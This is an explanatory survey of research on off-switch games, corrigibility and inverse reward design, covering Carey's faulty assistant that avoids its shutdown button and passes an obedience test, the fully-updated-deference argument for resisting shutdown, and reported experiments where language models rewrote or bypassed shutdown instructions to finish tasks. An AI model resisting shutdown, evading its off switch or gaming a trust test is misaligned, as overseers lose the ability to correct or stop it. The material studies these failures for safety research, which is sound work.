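Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a series of orders instead of a single off switch. At each step the human orders an action, and the assistant treats the order as evidence about the reward parameters θ before deciding whether to obey. They proved that the best such assistant obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. With anyone else, it gets more reward than a blindly obedient assistant by sometimes disobeying. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are best. Less rational people eventually gain more from its help, but it takes longer to learn from them because their orders are noisier evidence.

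The proofs assume that the assistant has the right model of what the human might care about. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, Milli and colleagues gave the assistant the wrong list of features. When features were missing, it disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When irrelevant features were added, it was more obedient than it needed to be but still learned what the human wanted. They concluded that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

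They also found advantages in a cruder method of inference, which picks the θ that makes the orders most probable and ignores the prior. An assistant that uses this method follows the human's first order if at least one assistant that acts on an estimate of θ would. Assuming the wrong β doesn't change its actions, but it may change those of a fully Bayesian assistant.

The assistant can use this to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders regardless of what it infers, and checks how often the θ inferred from each order alone would have led it to the action ordered. If the rate is well below 100%, its model is probably wrong and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them in the long run when none were.

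### Errors in the assistant's own model

Such assistants sometimes ignore a shutdown command, and the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate about whether this is a feature or a bug. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that it is a bug, because people want an off switch mainly for when something has gone wrong with the program, and the earlier proofs may no longer apply then.

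In Carey's example, the assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the assistant calculates 2 + 52θ instead. It then values the risky action at 2 or 54, both more than 1, so it takes that action whatever the human orders and however much it learns about θ. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, the action is actually worth −50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. The other 95% can contribute at most 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever the human does.

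Adding a shutdown button after the risky action doesn't help, because the faulty assistant still expects to gain by carrying on. If the designers instead hard-wire the assistant to obey the button, the human can order the safe action and press the button if the assistant takes the risky one. This strategy earns 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

But a faulty assistant that can avoid the button altogether will do so. Carey considered rewarding the assistant for shutting down. If the reward is large, the assistant shuts down even when working properly. If the reward only matches what it would have earned by continuing, its choice depends on whether avoiding the button leaves it slightly better or worse off. Carey recommended a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, and thought it feasible to describe a system with no incentive to remove the module,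 but did not provide a design.

Carey also found that a faulty assistant can pass the test that Milli and colleagues devised. An assistant that mistakes two different actions for the same one will predict the human's orders perfectly during the trial period and then keep performing the worse of the two.

These examples are consistent with the theorems, which require the assistant's belief to be correct given the evidence, but they show how much depends on that condition. Carey argues, but does not measure, that errors are likely because exact reasoning about every possible reward function is intractable, so designers will have to take shortcuts. A poor prior can make the belief wrong even without a programming error, as in Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-building task. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions that are sufficient for a form of obedience to shutdown requests: the assistant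 can work out the human's values, controls whether it shuts down and knows what the human has observed, and the human never requests shutdown needlessly. These conditions hold only in restricted circumstances.

### Deference that fades as the assistant learns

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged another limitation, which is that the assistant in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision at the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an Arbital article from AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's circle, develops this into a general objection.

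Its example has three candidate reward functions, all equally likely. The assistant starts to act on one of them, sees that its programmers are about to switch it off, and concludes that one of the other two must be correct. A compromise between those two would serve neither well. The humans know which is right, so the assistant may do better to shut down and leave the work to them. But it could also prevent the shutdown, study the humans until it knows which reward function is right, and then pursue that one itself.

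The same reasoning applies to the cream. If the helper can block the switch without penalty and find out for certain what the cook wants, blocking and investigating is worth 6, the same as waiting for a cook who never errs. If the cook errs one time in ten, waiting is worth only 5. The helper then does better by investigating for itself, as long as it would be wrong less than one time in ten.

This would do little harm unless the assistant ended up with the wrong goal, which is Arbital's concern. The assistant's prior determines what it concludes from any given evidence, and if the prior excludes the true reward function, more evidence cannot lead the assistant to it. Once it has learned all it can, it will resist shutdown like a machine with a fixed, wrong goal, and a capable assistant could foresee this and resist from the start. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated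 Deference* (2022) illustrates the argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to defer only until it asks what the colour is. Making the colour impossible to learn wouldn't help, because the AI then couldn't learn anything about it from how humans used the off switch.

Russell replied in the same article. One objection was that a method for learning human preferences only moves the problem up a level, since someone still has to get the method right. Russell answered that by this logic an algorithm for square roots would be no better than guessing the root of a trillion-digit number. Russell also maintained that the original paper's reasons for accepting shutdown still applied, because the assistant starts from a weak prior and converges only gradually. Yudkowsky agreed that learning preferences is an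 improvement on writing them all down, but argued that if the method learns the wrong thing, the AI still does best by extracting the information it needs from people and carrying on, never by letting itself be shut down.

In the off-switch game itself, waiting for a rational human is always at least as good as acting, so "never" is too strong. But the proof doesn't cover an assistant that can learn what people want by other means, and gradual convergence doesn't help if the prior excludes the truth. Much depends on how broad a prior designers can build, and on how easily an assistant could learn what people want while keeping them away from the switch.

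### When the assistant knows something the human doesn't

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant to the decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

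| Operating system (only the human knows) | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for approval, the human should allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average reward of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. Suppose instead that the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. The human then knows that a request for approval means the code is modern, and again allows it only on version 2.0. The average reward rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. So even with a shared reward and a perfectly rational human, the best assistant sometimes acts without waiting for approval.

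Garber and colleagues proved that always waiting is still optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the human already knows. If the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to wait. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always waits when the human sees only the first digit of the version number, and the average reward is 1. When the human can see the full number, the average rises to 4/3, but the assistant runs one type of code without asking.

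Letting the assistant send messages has a similar effect. If it can report everything it has observed, always deferring is optimal again. But if the number of possible messages is limited, adding one more can change its best policy from always deferring to almost never deferring. In all these cases the human's expected reward stays the same or rises, so less deference isn't necessarily bad for the human. It is a problem for a designer who wants deference as protection against errors in the reward function. This model leaves out such errors.

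### Incomplete preferences and a separate rule for shutdown

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, studied an assistant that learns from a person's choices between pairs of options. They proved that if the person sometimes errs, an assistant that keeps only a single best estimate of the reward never gains by deferring. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy choices, the assistant with a single estimate never deferred, while assistants that kept even a rough measure of their uncertainty sometimes did. Any penalty for consulting the person must also be small for an assistant to defer, and if there is one, an assistant with no uncertainty won't defer even to a rational person.

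People can also appear irrational because of the way researchers collect their choices. Someone who cares about both taste and health may be unable to rank two meals. If a form requires an answer, they may contradict themselves by weighing taste more heavily one day and health the next. An assistant that treats these contradictions as mistakes has less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues note that RLHF usually forces such choices. They propose letting people say that two options are incomparable, and having the assistant learn several reward functions instead of one. They proved that deferring to a rational human is then never worse than the alternatives.

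Other researchers have studied shutdown without relying on uncertainty about the goal. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to prevent or cause their shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. One response is to give the agent incomplete preferences. *What’s Hard About The Shutdown Problem* discusses Sami Petersen's work of this kind, which is meant to complement Thornley's approach.

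Benavoli and colleagues instead propose a strict order of priorities. A bonus for following the shutdown instruction would have to be larger than anything the assistant could gain by disobeying. That amount grows with the number of tasks it has to do, so no finite bonus is always enough, and an infinite bonus would make the differences between tasks disappear. They therefore rank the options first by obedience to the shutdown instruction and use the value of the task only to break ties, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. This satisfies their requirements for safe shutdown in the model. But it builds obedience in as a rule, whereas the off-switch game derived it from uncertainty, and they leave implementation to future work.

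### From the models to real systems

The non-negative Δ, the five-number formula and the file-deletion result are theorems about small games, and they hold for any system that meets their assumptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about objectives leads to safer designs. This is a claim about real machines, and the theorems support it only as far as those machines resemble the model. The same is true of Arbital's prediction that a learned goal will end up far from what people want. The experiments by Milli and colleagues and by Benavoli and colleagues used simulated humans.

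Benavoli and colleagues describe shutdown experiments that Schlatter and others ran on language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers gave a model a series of tasks and warned it that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Some models sometimes rewrote or bypassed the shutdown instruction so that they could finish, even when told to allow shutdown. Most were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which normally takes precedence, than when it was in the user's message. Benavoli and colleagues explain the resistance as reward maximisation, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish that. The experiments also don't test the off-switch theorem, because nobody built these models to keep an explicit belief about a human's reward and choose the best action under it.

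## 2017: treating a written reward as evidence of what its author wants

In the off-switch games, the assistant learns about the human's reward from what the human does. Engineers usually give a machine its goal more directly by writing a reward function, which the machine then optimises exactly as written. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that the machine should treat the written reward, too, as evidence of what the engineers want.

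In their example, a robot has to cross open ground to a target. Its designer, who is the human in this setting, wants it to arrive quickly and keep off the grass, and writes a reward function that produces this behaviour on training maps of grass and dirt. Then the robot comes across lava, which the designer never thought of. The reward function contains no penalty for lava, so the robot drives straight in. The written function is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is what the designer wants. The two lead to the same behaviour on the training maps but not on the map with lava.

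Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their proposal to the way people interpret speech. A listener who hears "Some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. Similarly, the robot should infer which true rewards would have led a designer, working with those particular maps, to write this proxy. If the maps had no lava, the lack of a lava penalty is little evidence that the designer doesn't mind lava.

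Hadfield-Menell argues in the dissertation that written rewards are still a good way for a designer to communicate with a robot that won't take them literally. Nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by controlling each motor directly, and a clumsy command may not be the best action under any reward function, in which case a robot that runs IRL will never follow it. A written reward always fits at least one goal, because the reward function itself is a possible goal.

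### The model and its cost

Inverse reward design (IRD) starts from a proxy with parameters θ̃ and a training environment M̃, which is an MDP without its reward function. The robot also needs a set of candidate true rewards and a model of how the designer expected it to behave under any given reward. All rewards are weighted sums of features, as in Abbeel and Ng's driving example. The main assumption is that designers tend to write proxies that lead to high true reward in the training environment:

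P(θ̃ | θ, M̃) ∝ exp(β θ · φ̃).

Here φ̃ is the average feature total that the robot collects in M̃ when it optimises the proxy, so θ · φ̃ is the true reward of that behaviour. This is the Boltzmann formula again, but the human's action is now writing a reward function, and β sets how well the human writes it.

The proxy enters the formula only through the behaviour it produces in training, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour there count as the same evidence. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) also treats the true reward as unknown and the proxy as random, but assumes that the proxy is independent of the environment once the true reward is fixed. In IRD, the robot can work out what the designer may have overlooked because the proxy depends on the training environment.

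Bayes' rule turns the formula into a belief about the true reward:

P(θ | θ̃, M̃) ∝ P(θ) exp(β θ · φ̃) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = ∫ exp(β θ · φ(θ′)) dθ′.

The integral runs over every proxy θ′ the designer could have written, and φ(θ′) is the feature total that θ′ would have produced. Without Z(θ), the robot would favour reward functions that give everything a high score. Dividing by Z(θ) scores the proxy's behaviour relative to what other proxies would have achieved.

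Computing each φ(θ′) requires solving a planning problem, and the robot needs Z(θ) for every candidate θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One replaces the integral with a sum over a random sample of proxies. The robot plans once for each proxy in the sample and reuses the results for every candidate. For each candidate, it also solves one more planning problem to find the best behaviour under that candidate, and adds the corresponding term to the sum. Adding this term helped in practice, probably because the largest term dominates a sum of exponentials.

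The other approximation integrates over all possible paths instead of all possible proxies, which turns the problem into maximum entropy IRL. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the proxy, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers the reward from them. The more the robot trusts the designer, the larger β is.

### Why the robot stays unsure about lava

In a small example of what the robot learns, the training map has two routes to the target, a six-step dirt path and a four-step shortcut with two steps on grass. Each step has a reward of −1. Each grass cell adds either 0 or −3, and each lava cell is worth either +10 or −10. The robot considers all four combinations equally likely. The example assumes that β = 1 and that half of the possible proxies lead to each route.

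The designer's proxy sends the robot along the dirt path, for a true reward of −6. The shortcut would have earned −4 if the designer doesn't mind grass and −10 if they do. A designer who doesn't mind grass would therefore write a proxy that leads to the dirt path with probability 1/(1 + e²) ≈ 0.12, and one who does mind would write such a proxy with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.98. The robot's belief that the designer minds grass rises from 0.50 to 0.89.

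Neither route crosses lava, so the value of lava appears in none of these sums. It therefore affects neither the numerator nor Z(θ), and the robot's belief about lava stays at 50–50, even if the proxy assigns lava a number. The robot keeps its prior uncertainty about terrain that was missing from training, but becomes more certain about terrain that influenced the choice of route.

A wide belief doesn't keep the robot out of the lava by itself. Suppose the test map has a four-step route with one lava cell and a detour of eight steps on dirt:

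| Route | If lava is worth −10 | If lava is worth +10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across the lava | −14 | +6 | −4 | −14 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that takes a proxy with no lava penalty literally sees costs of 4 and 8 and crosses the lava. A robot that plans for the average of its belief does the same. Only a robot that compares the worst cases takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore used risk-averse planning: the robot draws a sample of reward functions θᵢ from its belief and picks the path ξ with the best worst case,

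max over ξ of min over i of θᵢ · φ(ξ).

This rule departs from Ramachandran and Amir's result, which favours planning for the average reward. The planning rule makes the agent cautious, and the inference only determines where the caution applies. A more pessimistic prior could have the same effect. If lava were worth +10 or −30 at even odds, the route across it would average −14, and an agent planning for the average would avoid it.

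Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison. The behaviour in training shows only how much better one path is than another, so the zero point of each sampled reward is arbitrary. Suppose the robot is choosing between options A and B and measures both relative to B. Then B always scores 0, and A has a negative worst case unless it is at least as good as B under every sampled reward. The robot therefore nearly always picks whichever option it uses as the reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points: the starting position, the robot's typical behaviour in training, and a measure of the total reward available on the map. Using the starting position makes the robot tend to stay where it is when it is very unsure. Using typical training behaviour worked best, perhaps because the test maps still had paths much like the training ones.

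Taking the worst case separately for each step of the path, instead of once for the whole path, improved results even more. This is more pessimistic, but it works better with a limited sample of rewards. For each type of terrain, it needs only one sampled reward that marks the terrain as dangerous, whereas the whole-path rule needs a single sampled reward that gets the worst case right for every type at once.

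### Four tests in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They counted how often the robot's path touched lava when it took the proxy literally and when it used each of the two approximations.

| Condition | What the robot senses | How the proxy can fail |
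|---|---|---|
| Side effects | a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava | its weight on lava made no difference in training |
| Reward hacking | two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target | it relies on one sensor, which mistakes lava for the target |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, with no lava indicator | its linear formula gives lava an arbitrary score |
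| Classifier features | the same 50 numbers | its classifier has to label lava as dirt, grass or target |

Reward hacking means optimising a proxy in a way that makes the true reward worse. In the second condition, the two sensors always agree in training, so a reward that relies on the other sensor explains the proxy equally well. On the test map, the sensors disagree about lava. The risk-averse robot then heads for a cell that both sensors identify as the target, while the robot that takes the proxy literally may go to the lava if the lava is closer.

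The last two conditions are more realistic, because the robot has no feature for a danger that nobody foresaw. The designer values the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. For the raw observations, the designer fits a linear formula to 1,000 examples of these terrains. The familiar terrains determine only some combinations of the 50 weights, so many reward functions that penalise lava fit the training behaviour as well as the proxy does.

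IRD with risk-averse planning reduced contact with lava in the first two conditions, and the results with raw observations were essentially the same. The classifier condition was much harder for every method, because the classifier labels each cell separately and has a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava cell for a target. IRD also did worse because it had to both find a linear reward that matched behaviour the robot had planned using the classifier's labels and estimate how uncertain that reward was. The results appear only in a bar chart without exact figures, with an axis marked up to 40% of runs for the first two conditions and 80% for the last two.

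The score counts contact with lava but not whether the robot reached the target, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score. The only unfamiliar terrain in the tests was harmful, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the same caution would keep the robot away from "a giant pot of gold".

### What the inference takes for granted

The robot's uncertainty covers only the reward functions it considers possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that senses terrain as red, green and blue values. In Lavaland, lava is red, grass is green and the target is yellow, which is red plus green. Any weighted sum of the colour values must therefore score the target as the sum of lava and grass. If lava and grass are both bad, the target must score worse than either, so no reward function in the set is close to the true one. Carey's sign error and Arbital's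 objection to learned goals involve the same problem.

The robot must also know which environments the designer had in mind. If it wrongly believes that the training maps included lava on the shortest route, it will take the lack of a penalty as evidence that lava is harmless. A careful designer might also add a large lava penalty without testing it on a map with lava, and the robot would ignore it because it had no effect on behaviour in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that designers make simple random errors, and left systematic errors and tests with people to later work.

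*Correlated Proxies* (2024) handles a faulty proxy differently, by limiting how far the system optimises it. Most direct successors to IRD instead try to get better evidence from the designer.

### Asking the designer to compare rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) starts with a program that buys flights. Its user would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. The user adjusts the reward function until the program picks the best flight on the training list, a $7 nonstop, but forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one. The next time, it buys a cheap overnight flight. IRD cannot recover the missing preference, because it learns from that reward function only that the $7 flight was the best on the list.

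Their method asks the user to choose between a few reward functions. In the example, both options ignore stopovers, but one would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime flight. The user wants neither flight, but choosing the $8 one shows that avoiding the night matters more to them than saving $2. Comparing second-rate options can reveal a lot. A perfectly rational designer who picks the best of ten proxies gives one of 10 possible answers, whereas a series of pairwise choices can reveal the full ranking, which has about 3.6 million possibilities.

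The program chooses the question whose answer it expects to be most informative about the true reward, and avoids questions the user would find hard to answer reliably. Questions with few options also make the normalising constant quick to compute, because it sums over only those options. The program can solve the planning problems for a pool of proxy rewards in advance. In another version, the user sets the weights of one or a few features while the program fixes the rest.

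Mindermann and colleagues tested this on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each, and on a 10 × 10 grid with 20 objects to approach or avoid. Even when chosen at random, small questions led to lower regret in new environments than full IRD after as few as five answers, although larger questions did better at first. Choosing the questions actively improved the results further. But the test conditions were very favourable, because the "designer" was a program that followed the Boltzmann formula with exactly the β that the inference assumed.

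In one experiment, the true reward depended on interactions between features, but the program considered only linear rewards, so the true reward was outside its assumed set. The program became confident and still had high regret. It did well when it considered the right kind of reward, even though its questions used only linear ones.

These questions still cannot determine the value of lava if the training map has none. Two reward functions that differ only on lava then produce the same path, so the designer sees no difference to judge. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest designing new training environments.

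### More environments, and tests with people

A designer with several training environments can write a separate proxy reward for each. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) combines these proxies by multiplying their IRD probabilities. Its user studies covered first grid maps, then motion planning for a seven-jointed robot arm near a person and fragile objects. In the grid study, 30 participants saw the path that a hidden true reward would produce on each of five maps, and adjusted sliders until their own reward produced the same path.

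Across the two studies, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments, and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant features, and otherwise the two approaches did about equally well. The robot planned for the average reward under its belief, so the studies tested IRD's inference without its cautious planning.

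In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had the robot choose the environments. After each proxy reward, the robot proposes the environment it expects to reduce its uncertainty most, and the designer revises the reward. In a simplified driving task, the method found failures on roads that looked easy, including a nearly empty one where the car crashed. Fourteen robotics experts, all from the researchers' own institution, also tried the method. Their rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions or leaving the road, when the robot chose the environments than when environments were chosen at random or by a difficulty ranking.

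This could settle the value of lava, but only if the simulator can generate maps with lava in them. He and Dragan note that the method works best when the development environments cover everything the robot will meet later. The method also has to solve a planning problem for every sampled reward in every environment it considers. That was feasible for a simple car model whose motion the program could calculate directly. He and Dragan call the straightforward approach intractable when each planning problem needs its own run of reinforcement learning, and they leave open how to combine the method with reinforcement learning efficiently.

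## 2017 to 2024: what behaviour can and cannot reveal about a reward

Every method so far assumes something about how people act on their goals, usually that they choose the best action or make only random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, such as forgetting, putting things off and overrating their chances, and someone who makes the same mistake every day can seem to want the result. From 2017 onwards, researchers studied what behaviour can reveal when the assistant doesn't know how rational the person is, and how much damage a wrong assumption does.

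### Why different rewards can fit the same behaviour

Doubling every reward leaves the person's best choices the same, and so does adding 5 to every reward, as long as no choice makes the task longer or shorter. A helper can plan with any of these versions of the reward and do equally well.

A less obvious change works like a loan. Suppose a person can walk straight home or stop at a café on the way, with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Add 900 to the reward for entering the café and take 1,000 off the reward for leaving it. Seen from the start of the walk, the repayment counts for 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, so the loan cancels out and the best route is the same as before. The general form of this change, potential shaping, assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

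R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 1,000 for the café and 0 everywhere else. Skalse and Abate (2023) showed in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, a positive scale factor, and changes that leave the average reward of every action the same.

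Changes of the last kind are harmless only while the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a grid with a slippery floor, where a step to the right is equally likely to land straight ahead, on one diagonal or on the other. If each landing is worth 1, the average is 1. The average is also 1 if landing straight ahead is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2, so the person behaves identically in both cases. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, a step to the right is worth 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

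Watching the same person on a dry floor would resolve the ambiguity. Observing behaviour in more environments can remove this kind of ambiguity, and the assistant may not need to remove all of it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that a learned reward carries over to new environments if the transition tables of the training environments are linearly independent, even if those environments don't fully determine the reward.

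Observing a person in more environments may not help if the assistant doesn't know how the person turns goals into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that favouring the simplest explanation of the person's behaviour doesn't solve this problem.

### Any behaviour fits any reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner includes all the person's skills, habits and biases. The assistant tries to infer R but observes only the policy π = p(R). To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the assistant already knows the whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation.

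"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proved that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The one-line proof is to let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. The policy alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Nobody believes that people have planners like that, but the assistant can't learn this from the policy. Consider a cook who salts the soup, forgets having done so, and salts it again. Here are five explanations, in which leaving the soup alone is always worth 0:

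| Explanation | Reward for salting unsalted soup | Reward for salting it again | How the cook chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetful | +1 | −1 | takes the best action, but forgets the first salting | salt once, then stop |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | salts, whatever the reward | anything, since nothing matters |
| Greedy | +1 | +1 | takes the action with the highest immediate reward | salt at every chance |
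| Anti-greedy | −1 | −1 | takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | keep all salt out |
| Forgetful, reversed | −1 | +1 | does what a forgetful cook with the opposite reward would do | oversalt the soup |

The indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations are Armstrong and Mindermann's three degenerate pairs, and they exist for any policy. The greedy explanation gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The anti-greedy explanation reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward, so the two changes cancel out. Reversing both signs also turns any sensible explanation into its opposite, as in the last row.

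All five explanations predict the same actions, so watching the cook for longer can't separate them. But they give the helper conflicting advice.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. An assistant could do the same by giving shorter explanations a higher prior probability. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object.

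Suppose the shortest full description of the cook's policy takes 10,000 bits. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the policy, so no explanation can be much shorter than that. The indifferent explanation consists of the policy, the instruction to ignore the reward, and a reward of zero, so it is only a few bits longer than the policy and close to the minimum. The greedy and anti-greedy explanations are nearly as short. The reversed explanation only adds two minus signs to the forgetful one, so comparing their lengths hardly helps to distinguish a reward function from its opposite.

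The forgetful explanation is probably longer than the degenerate ones, because it contains information that the policy lacks. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. The policy includes the prices people offered. A sensible explanation must also specify how much of each price was a mistake, which people disagree about. If a prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, 30 extra bits make it about a billion times less likely.

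The results about the degenerate and reversed explanations are theorems, provided that the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. The claim that sensible explanations are longer is only a conjecture, though a plausible one. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting computing time as well as length doesn't remove the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't remove it either, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair.

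### What the assistant stands to lose

An assistant that can't narrow down the reward might try to choose a policy that does tolerably well under every reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and others to show that this approach is limited, because for any policy there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

To see why, suppose that under R the best policy earns 10, the worst earns −10, and the assistant's policy earns 4. Its regret is 6. If the true reward is −R, the best policy earns 10 and the assistant's earns −4, so its regret is 14. Whatever policy the assistant follows, the two regrets add up to 20, the gap between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them must be 10 or more.

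This is a worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones. An assistant that could dismiss the absurd ones would do much better, but the theorem on planners shows that it can't do so from behaviour alone. It also needs a belief about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone can't supply this belief, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They compare this to David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is. The Boltzmann formula and the rule that people always choose a best action are both normative assumptions.

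### Three ways out

Yet people infer each other's goals all the time. Most people who saw the cook salt the soup twice would suspect forgetfulness, and few would suspect a wish to ruin dinner. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions that go beyond simplicity. This is encouraging because it means workable assumptions exist, but nobody has written them all down, and people don't entirely share them. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

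Another reply is that an assistant could learn people's biases on tasks where it knows the goal. If the cook is following a recipe that calls for one pinch of salt, the second pinch is evidence of forgetfulness, and the assistant can allow for that forgetfulness when it doesn't know the recipe. This requires the biases to be the same in both settings. It also requires the stated goal to be the real one, which researchers can't check directly. Shah and others tried to learn biases from demonstrations in 2019 and ran into practical difficulties.

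A third possibility is to examine how the person's brain reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a full house at poker, and only an unlikely pair of tens would let Bob win. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice decides to call. Alice may want the money and expect to win, judging Bob's hand by the odds. Or Alice may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose, judging the hand by Bob's confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead Alice to call. Examining the procedure Alice follows would show which reward applies, because Alice would calculate the odds in the first case and read Bob's manner in the second. With a human, though, someone would first have to work out which brain activity represents the odds and which represents Bob's manner.

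### How much a slightly wrong model costs

In practice, designers' assumptions about people are somewhat wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found that a small error in the human model can lead to a large error in the inferred reward, but that under certain conditions the error in the reward stays small.

The paper's bad case involves something like a slider that runs from 0 to 1. People with θ near 0 prefer low settings and people with θ near 1 prefer high ones, and their choices have some Boltzmann noise. The person in the example has θ near 0 but is also fixated on a tiny range of settings close to 1. The assistant doesn't know about the fixation, so when it sees the slider at 1, it infers that θ is near 1. Because the range is so narrow, the person's policy is almost identical to the one the assistant assumed.

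Hong and colleagues proved that such a person could exist for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of observations. The person's policy can be as close to the model as desired, and the observed actions can be the ones the person is most likely to take, yet the squared error in θ will still be more than half the largest possible. But the proof relies on the bias falling exactly on the actions in the data, which Hong and colleagues think is unlikely in practice.

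Their good case is a bound on the average squared error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · D.

θ* is the true value and θ̃ the inferred one. D measures how much the assumed policy differs from the real one, averaged over the situations the person gets into, and c is a constant that depends on the task. Halving D therefore halves the bound. The result requires both policies to be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, once an action has started to lose appeal as θ rises, it can't regain it. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. The condition can fail even in simple tasks. In one small grid, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between.

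Hong and colleagues tested how errors in a model of a person affect the reward inferred from that person's behaviour. They used three small grid worlds, where a simulated person chose between a distant goal worth 3 and a nearer stopping point worth 1. Moves went astray 30% of the time. Some simulated people underestimated this risk, and others cared too little about later rewards. In both cases, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred value of the goal.

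Hong and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad and the assistant has to infer where the pad is. The ten people who played it tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players, then changed the assistant's model of the player in steps from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the model did, with no sign of a sudden large error.

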